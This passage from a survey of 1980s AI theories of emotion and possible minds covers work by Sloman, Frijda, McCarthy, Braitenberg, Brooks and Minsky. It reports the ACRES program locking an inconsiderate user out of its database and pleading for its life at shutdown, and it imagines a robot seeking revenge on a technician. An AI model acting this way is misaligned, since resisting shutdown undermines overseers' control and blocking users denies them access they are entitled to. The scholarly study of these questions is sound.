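Defenders of the reward-based view can reply that the kitten's enjoyment of the chase is the reward. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to increase a reward signal, have similarly given programs an internal reward for discovering something new. Such a program may explore in much the same way as one with a built-in motive to explore, so watching the kitten play is not enough to decide between the two accounts.

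The two explanations predict different behaviour if the reward disappears. An animal that chases string only because it has learnt to expect enjoyment should gradually stop if the chase is no longer enjoyable. An animal with a reflex-like motive generator should go on forming the motive whenever it sees the string move, unless some other mechanism suppresses it. Reward could also strengthen a motive that began in this reflex-like way, and a map of possible minds would need to include that combination as well as the two pure cases.

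## Why Sloman and Croucher expected robots to have emotions

An attention filter works from rough estimates, so it will sometimes let a motive interrupt unhelpfully. In "Why Robots Will Have Emotions", a paper for a 1981 AI conference in Vancouver, Sloman and Croucher argued that some interruptions of this kind are what people call emotions, and that robots would be prone to them too.

### The argument of 1981

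Suppose a hospital has a robot that carries blood samples from the wards to the laboratory. It has to deliver each sample before it spoils, keep its battery charged, avoid the patients in the corridors and answer calls from nurses. These motives arise independently, often at times the robot can't predict, and it never has enough time or knowledge to think them all through.

By Simon's argument, the robot needs a process that can interrupt its other work, for example when a patient steps in front of it while it is planning a route. *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) looks back on the argument and describes this process as often "fast and therefore relatively stupid".

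Such a process will sometimes interrupt the robot at the wrong moment, or keep interrupting it about something it can't change. Sloman and Croucher thought a disturbance could begin when something fulfils or violates a motive, even if only in imagination, or when something triggers a motive generator. For example, if the lift breaks down while the robot is carrying an urgent sample, the violated motive may keep drawing the robot's attention back to the lift when it should be looking for another way down.

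So far these are claims about engineering, which people can test by building robots. The final step, that some of these disturbances are emotions, is partly a claim about what the word "emotion" means. Someone who thinks an emotion is essentially a bodily feeling could accept all the engineering claims and still deny that the robot has emotions.

### By-product or component

Sloman and Croucher thought a robot's emotions would be a side effect of other useful parts, like the heat of a car engine, rather than something a designer adds because it is useful, like brakes. In *Emotions*, a 1990 post to an online discussion, Sloman wrote that the mechanisms an intelligent agent needs are "INCIDENTALLY" capable of generating emotional states (the capitals are his).

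In 2004 Sloman added that disruptive emotions can interfere with sensible decisions. He also stated the conclusion more carefully than the title of the 1981 paper does. The mechanisms make emotional states possible, but a robot could have these mechanisms and never enter such a state, just as a well-driven car may never overheat.

Sloman complained that many readers had taken the paper to show that intelligence requires emotions. For example, *Analysis of a model of emotions* (Moffat, Frijda and Phaf, 1993) cited it for the claim that a machine with limited power and knowledge would have to be emotional to survive. Boden, who knew Sloman's work well, wrote in a commentary on a later paper from his group that emotions are "essential to any complex intelligent system" (reproduced in Beaudoin's blog post *More about the significance of mental perturbance*). However, she was describing emotions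 as mechanisms that control and schedule. Sloman agreed that a complex system needs such mechanisms but didn't call them emotions.

The IBM researchers Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck write in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* that many designers of intelligent systems no longer ask whether to incorporate emotion and motivation, only how. If Sloman and Croucher were right, designers have to build in the motives, but the emotions will arise without being designed, and the problem is to control them.

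The best-known argument for emotions as a component came from the neurologist Antonio Damasio in 1994. He had patients with frontal lobe damage who showed little emotion and made disastrous decisions, and he concluded that good decisions depend on emotion. Sloman objected that the two abilities might rely on some of the same mechanisms, so that damage could impair both, just as a power cut stops both a fridge and a radio although the fridge doesn't need the radio. This is a fair criticism of the inference, but Damasio's group had other evidence. In a gambling experiment, healthy players began to sweat slightly before making risky choices, while the patients did not and went on losing. This suggests that a bodily signal helps people choose, but it doesn't show that every good decision-maker needs one.

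Sloman suspected that part of the disagreement was about what the word "emotion" meant. If it covers every goal and preference, then of course intelligent action requires emotion, because an agent without preferences has no reason to do one thing rather than another.

### What anger requires

Suppose a technician called Tom holds the lift open to finish a chat while the hospital robot waits with an urgent sample. On the kind of analysis Sloman gave in the 1980s, the robot is angry with Tom if it believes that he has violated its motive to deliver the sample in time and that he could have acted otherwise. It must also acquire a new motive, to do something unpleasant to Tom, and want this as an end in itself. The new motive must also disturb its other thinking, so that it keeps coming back to Tom when it should be planning the rest of its round.

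Changing one of these conditions gives a different state. If the robot believes that the lift got stuck by itself, it may be frustrated, but it isn't angry with anyone. If it wants to report Tom only to keep the lift free in future, it has made a practical decision. If it wants to get back at Tom but can put the matter aside whenever it has work to do, it bears a grudge but isn't in an emotional state, at least as the 1981 paper defines one. If it only expects Tom to hold the lift, and can't stop thinking about what will happen to the sample, it is anxious.

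Sloman analysed longing similarly in his 1982 paper "Towards a Grammar of Emotions". To long for its mother, a child must be able to represent her, believe that she is not there, imagine being with her and want that, and be somewhat preoccupied with wanting it.

Many systems can't be angry in this sense because they lack at least one of the necessary parts. A thermostat has no beliefs about people and no train of thought that a motive could disturb. MYCIN could reason about patients, but it had only the goals that its rules gave it, and nothing could distract it from them. A chess program predicts its opponent's moves but doesn't hold the opponent responsible for anything. A dog can attack someone who has taken its food, but it probably doesn't think that the person could have acted otherwise.

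The emotions a system can have therefore depend on the rest of its architecture, which may be why Sloman's 1984 list has no separate entry for emotion. Sloman pointed out that a person and a rabbit in the path of the same stampede may both be afraid, but that the person's fear can be complex in ways the rabbit's cannot. Similarly, only some species can want revenge on a particular individual for a particular act, and keep that desire for a long time while doing other things. A single entry for emotion would not show these differences. Sloman proposed to work out systematically which states each combination of mechanisms would allow, and hoped for something like the periodic table, though much more complicated.

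### Emotions as signals

The journal *Cognition and Emotion* began in 1987, and its first volume contained Sloman's "Motives, Mechanisms and Emotions" and two rival theories. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) agreed with Sloman that emotions belong to systems with several goals and limited resources, but they held that emotions have functions of their own and are "not just" side effects.

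Oatley and Johnson-Laird pictured the mind as a set of modules, each with its own goal. Two modules can each wait for the other and so do nothing. One remedy is a hierarchy in which higher modules call on lower ones, and they put something like a computer's operating system at the top. The modules exchange two kinds of message. Some have an internal structure and represent things, as a sentence does, but it takes time to reason about them. Emotion signals are cruder, represent nothing and, in their view, are older in evolution. These signals work more like hormones, spreading through the whole system to switch some modules on and others off.

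For example, someone watching television alone in a house hears a door open. Before the person has worked out who might be at the door, an emotion signal interrupts the viewing, puts the whole system into a mode of readiness to escape or respond, and keeps it wary for a while. Oatley and Johnson-Laird proposed at least five such modes, each of which tends to suppress the others.

| Mode | What has happened to the plan | What the mode prepares |
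|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Its parts are succeeding | Carry on, with small changes |
| Sadness | A major plan has failed or a goal is lost | Do nothing, or look for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens the person's safety | Stop and watch, or escape |
| Anger | Something blocks the plan | Try harder, or attack |
| Disgust | Something tastes or seems foul | Reject it, or withdraw |

More complex emotions combine one of these modes with an interpretation. In Sloman and Croucher's example, Xavier promises to feed Yolande's cat while she is away, forgets, and arrives to find the cat gone. He is anxious at first, then feels remorse, a form of sadness, because he realises that Yolande will think him untrustworthy and that this conflicts with his idea of himself. A creature without a model of itself could be sad about the cat but not feel remorse.

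Oatley and Johnson-Laird can explain why a mood lasts long after the event that caused it, which interruption alone does not explain. They can also count quiet happiness as an emotion, although it interrupts nothing. They based their case for a small set of basic modes on studies in which people from different cultures recognised the same facial expressions, and on a 1983 experiment that found different bodily responses for different emotions. The bodily evidence has since weakened. In 2018 Erika Siegel and colleagues combined the results of about two hundred studies and found that emotions did not have reliably distinct patterns of heart rate, sweating and other bodily responses.

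Even if people have these five modes, other minds might have different ones. A robot that doesn't eat has no use for disgust at food. Oatley and Johnson-Laird also doubted that the machines of their time had any emotion modes. They wrote that a car-assembly robot would fail disastrously in conditions it was not built for, whereas a mammal would enter an emotional state and might still choose among a few alternatives.

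The two views of what emotions are for may be compatible. Oatley and Johnson-Laird noted that evolution often turns a side effect into something useful. For instance, delays tend to make chemical systems in the body oscillate, and some of these oscillations became clocks that follow day and night. The disturbances that Sloman and Croucher described could also have begun as by-products and later acquired a function in animals, though in a newly built robot they would still be only by-products.

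### Emotions as the servicing of concerns

*Can computers feel?* (1987), by Nico Frijda, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and J. Swagerman, came directly after Sloman's article in the same issue. It described emotion as part of how a system looks after its "concerns", which are its deep and lasting needs. An event that matters to an important concern takes priority over whatever else the system is doing and prepares it to act. For example, a hiker who sees a bear stops admiring the view and gets ready to run, because the bear matters to the hiker's concern for safety.

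Swagerman wrote a program called ACRES, which answered questions about a database, to try out the theory. Its concerns were, from most to least important, to stay running, to get prompt input, to get accurate input, to get varied input, to answer queries, and to turn a debugging display on or off. ACRES could also act on its concerns by stopping an inconsiderate user from changing the database and eventually from reading it.

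Moffat and colleagues published a session in which a user paused between commands and typed the same command seven times in a row. When asked for its last emotion, the program reported self-hatred at 89%, anger at 88% and disgust at 79%. When the user entered the command to shut it down, the program printed a plea for its life, then thanked the user for relenting. The messages seemed to make users type faster, although nobody had measured this.

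They also found faults, which they traced to the code. ACRES could switch from "angry" to "happy" in a moment because it had almost no memory. It could praise a user for typing quickly and scold the same user for being boring, since nothing checked the two messages against each other. It always responded to the same offence in the same way. The four most important of its six concerns counted as emotional only because the programmer had set the cut-off there.

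By Sloman and Croucher's standard, ACRES had little that could count as emotion. It printed emotional messages alongside its ordinary answers, and these messages hardly disrupted its work on the answers. The name "self-hatred" came from a procedure for labelling the program's states, and a program can easily print that label without being in anything like the state people use the word to describe. ACRES did show that ranked concerns can produce behaviour that users find plausibly emotional, which is a reason not to judge machines by their behaviour alone.

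Moffat and colleagues then suggested a better way to separate emotion from ordinary motivation. A hungry animal that finds food in the usual way is motivated but not emotional. If it finds none, it may become angry, then frustrated and finally desperate. If it then finds food, it will be enormously relieved, although it may be no hungrier than when it set out. On this proposal, emotion begins when the habitual response fails or seems likely to fail, and the problem starts to demand much more of the system. This is fairly close to Sloman's view, which also ties emotion to limited resources.

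### Whether interruption is enough

Sloman and Croucher's argument requires only that some disturbances be emotions, but they still have to explain which ones. An ordinary computer interrupts its work whenever somebody presses a key, and nobody thinks this makes it emotional. A person can also break off a conversation to answer the phone without feeling much. The anger example suggests that a disturbance is an emotion only if it comes from a motive that matters to the system and persists when the system has reason to attend to something else. This criterion excludes the key press and the phone call, though it leaves borderline cases.

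A person can also have an emotion without being disturbed at the time. A widow may be grieving for her husband even while work takes up all her attention. Sloman accepted this, and described grief, jealousy and similar states as long-term dispositions that become apparent only when something brings them to mind or when other demands subside. A theory of emotion as disturbance must therefore include the tendency to be disturbed as well as actual disturbance.

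### Body and feeling

In 1884 the American psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body. He thought that without the pounding heart and the trembling, nothing of fear would remain except a cold judgement that there is danger. If James was right, a robot without a body like ours could have every disturbance that Sloman and Croucher described and still have no emotions.

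Sloman partly agreed. In 1990 he wrote that the full range of human emotions, including nausea and being startled, would require either a physiology like ours or a simulation of its effects. But he thought that a mind with almost no body could be excited about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it failed. Anyone who has worked on a proof will recognise these states, and it seems arbitrary to deny that they are emotions because the heart doesn't beat faster.

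People with spinal injuries receive less information from their bodies, but in 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that they still reported intense emotions. This is some evidence against a strong version of James's theory, although it isn't decisive, because these people still have feeling in their faces and hormones in their blood.

The body may help to steady human moods, but a machine could get that steadiness in another way. Moffat and colleagues noted that hormones change more slowly than thoughts, which gives human moods an inertia that the program ACRES lacked. They suggested that even a short memory of its recent goals could have steadied ACRES in much the same way.

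Sloman held that a robot could be angry without feeling angry, because feeling an emotion takes additional mechanisms with which a system monitors itself. This sometimes happens in people too. Oatley and Johnson-Laird described a speaker who leans forward and talks loudly but doesn't feel any anger until somebody asks about it. Critics who think that self-monitoring can never amount to feeling will reject this account, as they reject functionalism in general.

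A more basic objection is that robots have no real motives that could be violated. According to Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), Boden argued in a lecture that computers don't care what happens and so will not take over the world. The blogger agreed that no computer of the time had anything quite like human motivation, but found no convincing reason in the lecture to think that computers could never have it. Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, traced affect in living things back to the movements of single-celled organisms, and concluded that adding anything like affect to a robot would not be easy.

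The hospital robot has several motives if a motive is an internal state that tends to produce or select actions in light of beliefs. It may have none if having a motive also requires caring about something as a living thing does, and in that case the 1981 argument fails at its first step. Even then, the robot would still break off its work, keep returning to what Tom did, and plan to get even, so people working near it would have much the same reason to be careful.

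### Whether a faster machine would need filters

The robot nursemaid needed a filter because it could not assess all three problems before the baby reached the ditch. A machine ten times faster would have had plenty of time to assess them without a filter. The argument therefore applies only to machines that are slow compared with the events around them, and Sloman restricted it to robots with limited resources in fast-changing environments.

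More speed helps a robot less when its problems interact. Ten errands can be done in 3,628,800 different orders. A robot with just enough time to compare them all could manage only twelve errands if it were a thousand times faster, because thirteen would take more than 1,700 times as long as ten. There are faster methods than comparing every order, but a robot with many motives can still run out of time.

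However fast the hospital robot thinks, it can't go to the laboratory and the charging point at once, so it will still have to break off one errand for another. With enough spare computing power, though, it could give each new problem to a separate process and interrupt itself only when that process had found a good reason, so it would seldom be disturbed even if it changed course often. A designer could also let it delete useless motives at will, which people can't do. Sloman and Croucher made a good case that a hard-pressed robot built roughly as people are is likely to have emotions, but a less convincing case that every intelligent robot will be prone to them.

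### Emotions by layer

From the late 1990s Sloman divided emotions according to the layer of the architecture they depend on. He took the terms "primary" and "secondary" from Damasio and added "tertiary". Primary emotions, such as being startled, need only mechanisms that react immediately to what is happening. Secondary emotions, such as apprehension and relief, need the ability to consider what might happen or might have happened. Tertiary emotions, such as infatuation, humiliation and the more tormenting kinds of grief, involve losing control of one's thoughts, which Sloman observed is possible only for a system that has some control over them in the first place.

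A person who hears a door open in an empty house may go through all three. The noise makes them jump. They then imagine a burglar and fear what he might do. Later, even though they know it was only the wind, they lie awake and can't stop thinking about it.

The scheme makes the 1981 theory more precise but narrower. Persistent disturbance describes the sleepless night well but the jump poorly, because the jump is over before there is any thinking to disturb. The scheme also changes which emotions to expect in the hospital robot. With fast reactions and a planner, the robot could be startled by a patient and apprehensive about a late sample. It would also need some way to observe and direct its own thinking before it could be unable to get Tom out of its mind.

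## Other 1980s accounts of the range of possible minds

Sloman thought a robot could have some emotions and lack others, depending on its parts. Other AI researchers took the same piecemeal view of other mental qualities. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) proposed ascribing qualities such as beliefs, wants and intentions to machines one at a time, without first deciding whether a machine has a mind. He wrote that present machines have "rather varied little minds", because few mental qualities apply to any one machine and the list differs from machine to machine. He declined to answer people who say that a machine must do some further thing before it has any mental qualities.

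### McCarthy's thermostat

According to McCarthy, saying that a machine believes something is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us predict, understand or repair the machine. He chose the thermostat as an example because it is simple, and partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the heating off at 21 and on at 19, and leave it unchanged in between. McCarthy ascribed to such a thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes.

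McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand one thermostat, but they are more useful for thermostats in general. One thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends as it warms and another an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs describe both. The beliefs can also guide repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was wrong; a controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. The system also did not know that it had failed, whereas a better system would have known and reported the failure.

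McCarthy thought no general formula could match a machine's physical states to beliefs, so he offered tests for judging a whole set of proposed beliefs. The set should be fairly consistent, include some obvious consequences of the beliefs in it, and change sensibly as new information arrives. It should make the machine's behaviour rational, meaning that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. It should also be as small as possible, so that we don't ascribe beliefs to stones.

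He compared this to solving a cryptogram. We can seldom prove that a cryptogram has only one solution, but two different solutions rarely both make sense unless the message is very short. A thermostat's behaviour is like a very short message. McCarthy mentioned a second reading of it, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he could not say which reading was better. His method is therefore least certain for the simplest minds on the map, though the choice between readings matters little for them.

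The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that a study of the mind should explain how people differ from thermostats, and that a theory that attributes beliefs to both fails to do this. McCarthy replied in *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), an early draft of a magazine article, that leaving out the easy cases is like starting the number system at two because nobody needs to count nothing or a single thing. This is a good answer to the charge that the thermostat is too trivial to include, but it doesn't answer Searle, who denied that a thermostat has beliefs even to a small degree.

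In a later draft, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy divided self-consciousness into at least three abilities. The first is knowing facts about one's own body as a physical object. The second is observing one's own mental processes and having wishes about them, such as wishing not to want a cigarette. The third is knowing that one is a being with beliefs and wants among others of the same kind. Because some of these are easy to program and nobody can show that animals have more than a few, he concluded that many programs are best described as partly self-conscious.

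McCarthy's approach is very close to Sloman's survey of what different systems can do. It contributes less to the explanations Sloman also wanted, because it does not distinguish the metal strip from the electronic sensor. Doyle and Pylyshyn were looking for a standard for deciding when two mechanisms are the same, but McCarthy did not need one.

### Braitenberg's crossed wires

Valentino Braitenberg, a brain anatomist in Tübingen, Germany, described fourteen types of imaginary machine in his short book *Vehicles* (1984), each more complicated than the last. The first has one sensor and one motor, and all it does is speed up where the sensor detects more of something, such as heat. Later ones have logic, memory and a kind of foresight. *Virtual Vehicles* calls this method synthetic, because Braitenberg designed the mechanisms from the bottom up and then asked what psychologically interesting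 behaviour they would produce.

His second type has two light sensors at the front, one on each side, and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it drives its motor. In version 2a each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, and in version 2b to the motor on the opposite side.

Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 8 and the right sensor reads 4, and each reading sets the speed of one wheel in centimetres per second. In vehicle 2a, the left wheel turns at 8 and the right at 4, so the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. As it moves away, both readings fall and it slows down. In vehicle 2b, the left wheel turns at 4 and the right at 8, so the vehicle veers left, towards the lamp. The readings then rise, and it speeds up until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg wrote that observers would tend to call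 2a a coward and 2b aggressive.

At the start, both vehicles move forward at the same average speed, 6 centimetres per second. If their wheels are 10 centimetres apart, they also turn at the same rate, about 23 degrees per second. They have the same number of sensors, motors and wires. Moravec's chart of computing power and memory would put them at the same point, and no other count of parts would distinguish them either. Yet they do opposite things, which makes them a simple illustration of Sloman's distinction between quantitative and structural variation.

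Braitenberg's third type has sensors that slow the motors down instead of speeding them up. Together the two types give four combinations.

| | Light speeds the motors up | Light slows the motors down |
|---|---|---|
| Wires straight | Turns away from the lamp | Turns towards the lamp and stops near it |
| Wires crossed | Turns towards the lamp and hits it | Lingers near the lamp, then turns away |

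Crossing the wires turns avoidance into approach in the first column and approach into avoidance in the second, so the effect of crossing them depends on the rest of the design. This complicates any map that treats dimensions separately, and is a further reason not to measure how far apart two minds are by counting their differences.

The change from 2a, the coward, to 2b, the aggressor, can also be made gradually. If the vehicle has four wires, so that each sensor drives both motors, the share of each signal that crosses over can vary. When a quarter crosses, the same lamp makes the left wheel turn at 7 and the right at 5, so the vehicle still avoids the lamp but more gently. When half crosses, it goes straight on, and when more than half crosses, it turns towards the lamp. A neural network might move between the two designs just as gradually as its connections change strength during training.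 A jump is necessary only if the vehicle is limited to two wires. The number of wires is itself part of the structure, so whether a discontinuity separates two designs can depend on which other designs are allowed.

The vehicles also show that a label such as "aggressive" reveals little about a mechanism. Neither vehicle has a motive in Sloman's sense, because nothing in it uses beliefs to select actions. Someone who saw only the collisions might well assume that 2b had a goal and a procedure for steering. Braitenberg thought it much easier to invent a machine that behaves in a certain way than to work out what is inside a machine from its behaviour alone.

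### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted robots that could cope with real rooms. Most robots of the time sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, made a plan and then acted, always in that order, so a failure at any stage stopped everything. In "A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot" (1986), Brooks instead divided the work into levels of competence. The lowest level only keeps the robot from hitting things. The next makes it wander, and the third makes it head for distant places it can reach. Further levels would build maps, notice changes, recognise objects, make plans and finally reason about how objects behave.

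Each level connects sensors to motors and keeps running when a designer adds another above it. A higher level can block signals in the levels below it and substitute its own. If a person steps in front of a robot heading for a far door, the lowest level turns the robot aside without waiting for the others, and the third level then corrects its course. If the third level breaks down, the robot still wanders without hitting anything.

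The order loosely follows evolution, in which animals moved about and avoided danger long before any of them planned or talked. Brooks later argued from this history that perceiving and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly easy once they are in place. He pointed out that evolution took some three billion years to get from single cells to insects, while writing and science are only a few thousand years old. These times are suggestive, but how long an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. MYCIN reasoned about infections with none of the lower levels, so a designer can start near the top.

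Within this family, robots do form a scale, because a robot with three levels can do everything a robot with only the lowest two can, but MYCIN is not on that scale. Sloman's later architectures also have layers, but the relations between the layers are more varied. These architectures also include motives and self-monitoring, which Brooks's first robots lacked.

### Physical symbol systems

Newell and Simon thought general intelligence could take only one basic form. In a 1975 lecture they proposed that only a physical symbol system can be generally intelligent, and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns that it can combine into larger expressions, as letters combine into words. It also has processes that create, copy, change and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for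 something else, such as a knight on a chessboard, and can also be an instruction that the system carries out.

Newell later defined an architecture as a symbol system, and Rosenbloom observes that this definition excludes many special-purpose computing devices. A thermostat would then have no architecture, and neither would Braitenberg's simpler vehicles. Sloman wanted the map of possible minds to include such systems, if only for comparison.

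Among generally intelligent systems, though, the hypothesis excludes less than it seems to. Given enough memory, a symbol system of this kind can run any program, including a chess player, a nursemaid with an attention filter, or a simulation of Brooks's layers. All of these are symbol systems at one level of description, but that classification doesn't describe how they differ at higher levels.

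Brooks rejected the hypothesis because his robots avoided chairs without any symbol for a chair. In 1993 Alonso Vera and Simon replied that the signals inside such robots are symbols too. This saves the hypothesis by widening "symbol" to cover nearly any internal signal that carries information, but the hypothesis then puts much weaker constraints on how minds must work. Neural networks have kept the dispute going. Nobody builds symbol structures into a language model by hand, but it reads and writes symbols and may have learnt to form structures of its own. Rosenbloom still describes identifying minds with symbol systems as controversial.

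### Minsky's case for convergence

Marvin Minsky, who had founded MIT's AI laboratory with McCarthy, applied a similar idea to aliens. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) argued that we could converse with intelligent aliens who wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. By intelligence he meant the ability to solve hard problems quickly. This excludes coral animals, which build on a larger scale than the pyramids but solve no new problems, and evolution, which needed a trillion bird-years to discover flight while people needed hundreds of person-years. He called his arguments "very weak" but stated them boldly for brevity.

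Minsky's first argument is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs the idea of an object to manage space and materials, and the idea of a goal to manage time. An imaginary critic asks why aliens could not perceive whole scenes at once without dividing them into things. Minsky answers that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2^50) subsets, so a mind that did not group features into objects would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. He expects any intelligent alien to have seven ingredients: subgoals, descriptions in terms of parts, symbols for causes, memories of similar problems, economical use of resources, planning, and enough self-awareness to look after itself.

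The second argument, which he called the sparseness principle, is that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical, because there are few simple sets of rules, while each can have an enormous number of consequences. For example, there are only 1,023 programs shorter than ten binary digits, counting the empty one, so they can produce at most 1,023 of the 10^30 or so possible strings of 100 binary digits. Changing one digit in a string that one of these programs produces will usually give a string that none of them produces. So if the consequences of a simple set of rules are changed slightly, one can't expect a slightly different set of simple rules to produce the result.

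Minsky's main example is arithmetic. If we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. By the time we have repaired everything, we have only renamed the numbers. If we instead make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 + 5 must equal 3. As a schoolboy, Minsky spent days looking for a kind of arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus, but none of his attempts worked.

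Minsky extended the argument to problem-solving. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s, worked towards a goal by replacing hard problems with easier ones. Minsky saw no way to prove that every intelligent being must solve problems this way, but he found it hard to imagine an intelligence that evolved without discovering the method.

### The experiment with small machines

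Minsky's evidence for sparseness came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They set out to examine all possible computers, represented as Turing machines, starting with the simplest. Each machine has a table of rules that specifies, for each internal state and symbol read, what to write, which way to move along the tape and which state to enter next.

Of the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did something more interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, again and again. Minsky called these A-machines and regarded what they did as counting. He supposed that B-machines, which count in a similar but not identical way, must appear much later in the list, so any mind searching through simple processes would find many A-machines before its first B-machine.

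The 1985 essay gives no exact number of machines. According to Wolfram Science, Minsky and others systematically studied all 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols in about 1961, which is probably the same work. Each machine's table has four entries, one for each pairing of a state with a symbol. Each entry specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions and one of two next states, so there are eight choices per entry and 8^4, or 4,096, possible machines. These choices include no separate instruction to stop, so either the machines that "just stopped" did so in some other way or the two counts used different conventions.

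*The Busy Beaver Game and the Meaning of Life* mentions a 1962 footnote in which Minsky and Bobrow announced that no machine with two states and two symbols can be universal, meaning able to run any program.

### From small machines to minds

If those were the machines in the experiment, none of them could have run a general program, let alone a mind. The uniformity Minsky saw among the first few thousand machines also disappears among slightly larger ones. There are 12^6, or about three million, machines with two states and three symbols, and in 2007 Alex Smith proved that one of them is universal, although its tape needs an elaborate pattern prepared in advance. One machine with five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. In effect, it does a kind of arithmetic that nobody would use for counting, repeatedly applying one of two rules to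 a number depending on the remainder when that number is divided by three.

"Counting" is also a generous description of what the A-machines do. Such a machine needs only two rules: on a mark, leave it and move right, and on a blank, write a mark and move right. The string gets longer, but the machine never uses its length to compare, add or remember anything. Minsky called these machines only the early seeds of arithmetic, and the experiment gives no evidence of how likely they are to develop into it.

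Minsky's stronger thesis was that anything resembling arithmetic either is arithmetic or is unthinkably complicated. Clock arithmetic is a counterexample. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, which differs from ordinary arithmetic, but the system is simple and useful. Minsky knew of such systems but thought them useless for keeping track of real things. This is hard to accept, since people use them to keep track of hours and weekdays. They may even be easier than ordinary arithmetic to implement on a finite machine, because a counter with a fixed number of digits has to return to zero eventually.

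Animals provide another counterexample. Fish, newly hatched chicks and monkeys can all tell larger groups from smaller ones, but only roughly, so they can tell 8 from 16 much more easily than 14 from 16. Evolution seems to have produced this approximate sense of number long before any creature counted exactly. Evolution searches by altering what already exists and keeping what is useful enough, and it evidently doesn't follow the order of Minsky's list. That order is also partly a matter of choice. In a programming language whose basic operation was doubling, doubling would come before adding one.

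Part of the argument still holds. A creature that has to keep exact track of many separate things will probably end up with the whole numbers, because nothing else does the job as simply. But this applies only to creatures that need exact counts. The language of the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, has no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues reported that Pirahã adults could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. Their brains are as capable of arithmetic as anyone's. If people can live well without exact numbers, an intelligent species might also do without them for a very long time, though perhaps not if it builds spaceships.

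Minsky's qualifications also support this. He thought his arguments might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival and control of the physical world. He also accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. Minds are complicated, so his argument is much stronger for a few ideas inside a mind than for the mind as a whole.

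### Shared ideas in different minds

Two minds can share the idea of number and have quite different architectures. The program that multiplied by looking up a table agreed on every product with the one that used repeated addition. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks trained to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Networks with slightly different designs learnt different procedures for getting the same answers, though nobody had programmed those procedures. People and aliens could therefore agree perfectly about arithmetic, as Minsky expected, and learn almost nothing from this about how the other's mind works.

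Minsky's seven ingredients are a more serious challenge to Sloman, because memory, planning and self-awareness are features of the mind itself. If every species able to send radio signals has all seven, several of Sloman's dimensions don't vary among such species. But Minsky was discussing only beings that can build spaceships, while Sloman's space also includes mice, infants and thermostats. Minds may well vary widely across the whole space but much less among spaceship builders. Even for those beings, Minsky's list covers only the jobs a mind has to do and leaves open whether it does them in series or in parallel, with one attention filter or none.

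McCarthy had stated both halves of this view in the notes to his 1979 paper. In one note he wrote that the problems people face largely determine the structure of the human intellect, so a Martian or a machine would need similar structures to solve similar problems. In another he wrote that networks of neurons can realise any mental structure, so nobody can work out how the brain is organised merely from the problems it can solve. The two notes are consistent only if the structures Martians share with us are fairly general, such as having beliefs about other agents' goals, and the finer organisation can differ.

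Motives can vary even more. Minsky argued that aliens would have the idea of a goal and a reason to economise, since time and materials are useful for almost any purpose, but his argument doesn't determine which goals they would have. He conceded this by adding the condition that the aliens must want to cooperate. McCarthy thought that human motives have many accidental features, which Martians might lack and programmers would not want to copy. By 1983 he expected computers to have whatever psychology suited their designers, and he warned that designers who tend to see users as idiots in need of control would build that attitude into their machines.

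## Design space, niche space and the CogAff schema

McCarthy thought that the problems a creature faces largely shape its mind, but that very different mechanisms could solve the same problem. From the early 1990s Sloman, by then at Birmingham, tried to account for both ideas by describing two spaces instead of one. Design space is the set of possible designs for minds, and niche space is the set of possible requirements for a design. A rat and a beetle under the same floorboards occupy different niches because they need different food and have different enemies.

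### One task, two animals

Desert ants in the Sahara search bare ground for dead insects and have to get home before the heat kills them. An ant keeps a running estimate of its distance and direction from the nest, so it can walk straight back when it finds food. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues glued stilts to the legs of ants that had reached a feeding place. On the way home the ants walked well past the nest, apparently because their estimate was based on steps of the usual length.

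A rat that finds food in a barn also has to get home. Rats can keep a similar estimate, but they also learn the layout of a place and can often find another route when something blocks the usual one. Ants use landmarks too, though probably less flexibly.

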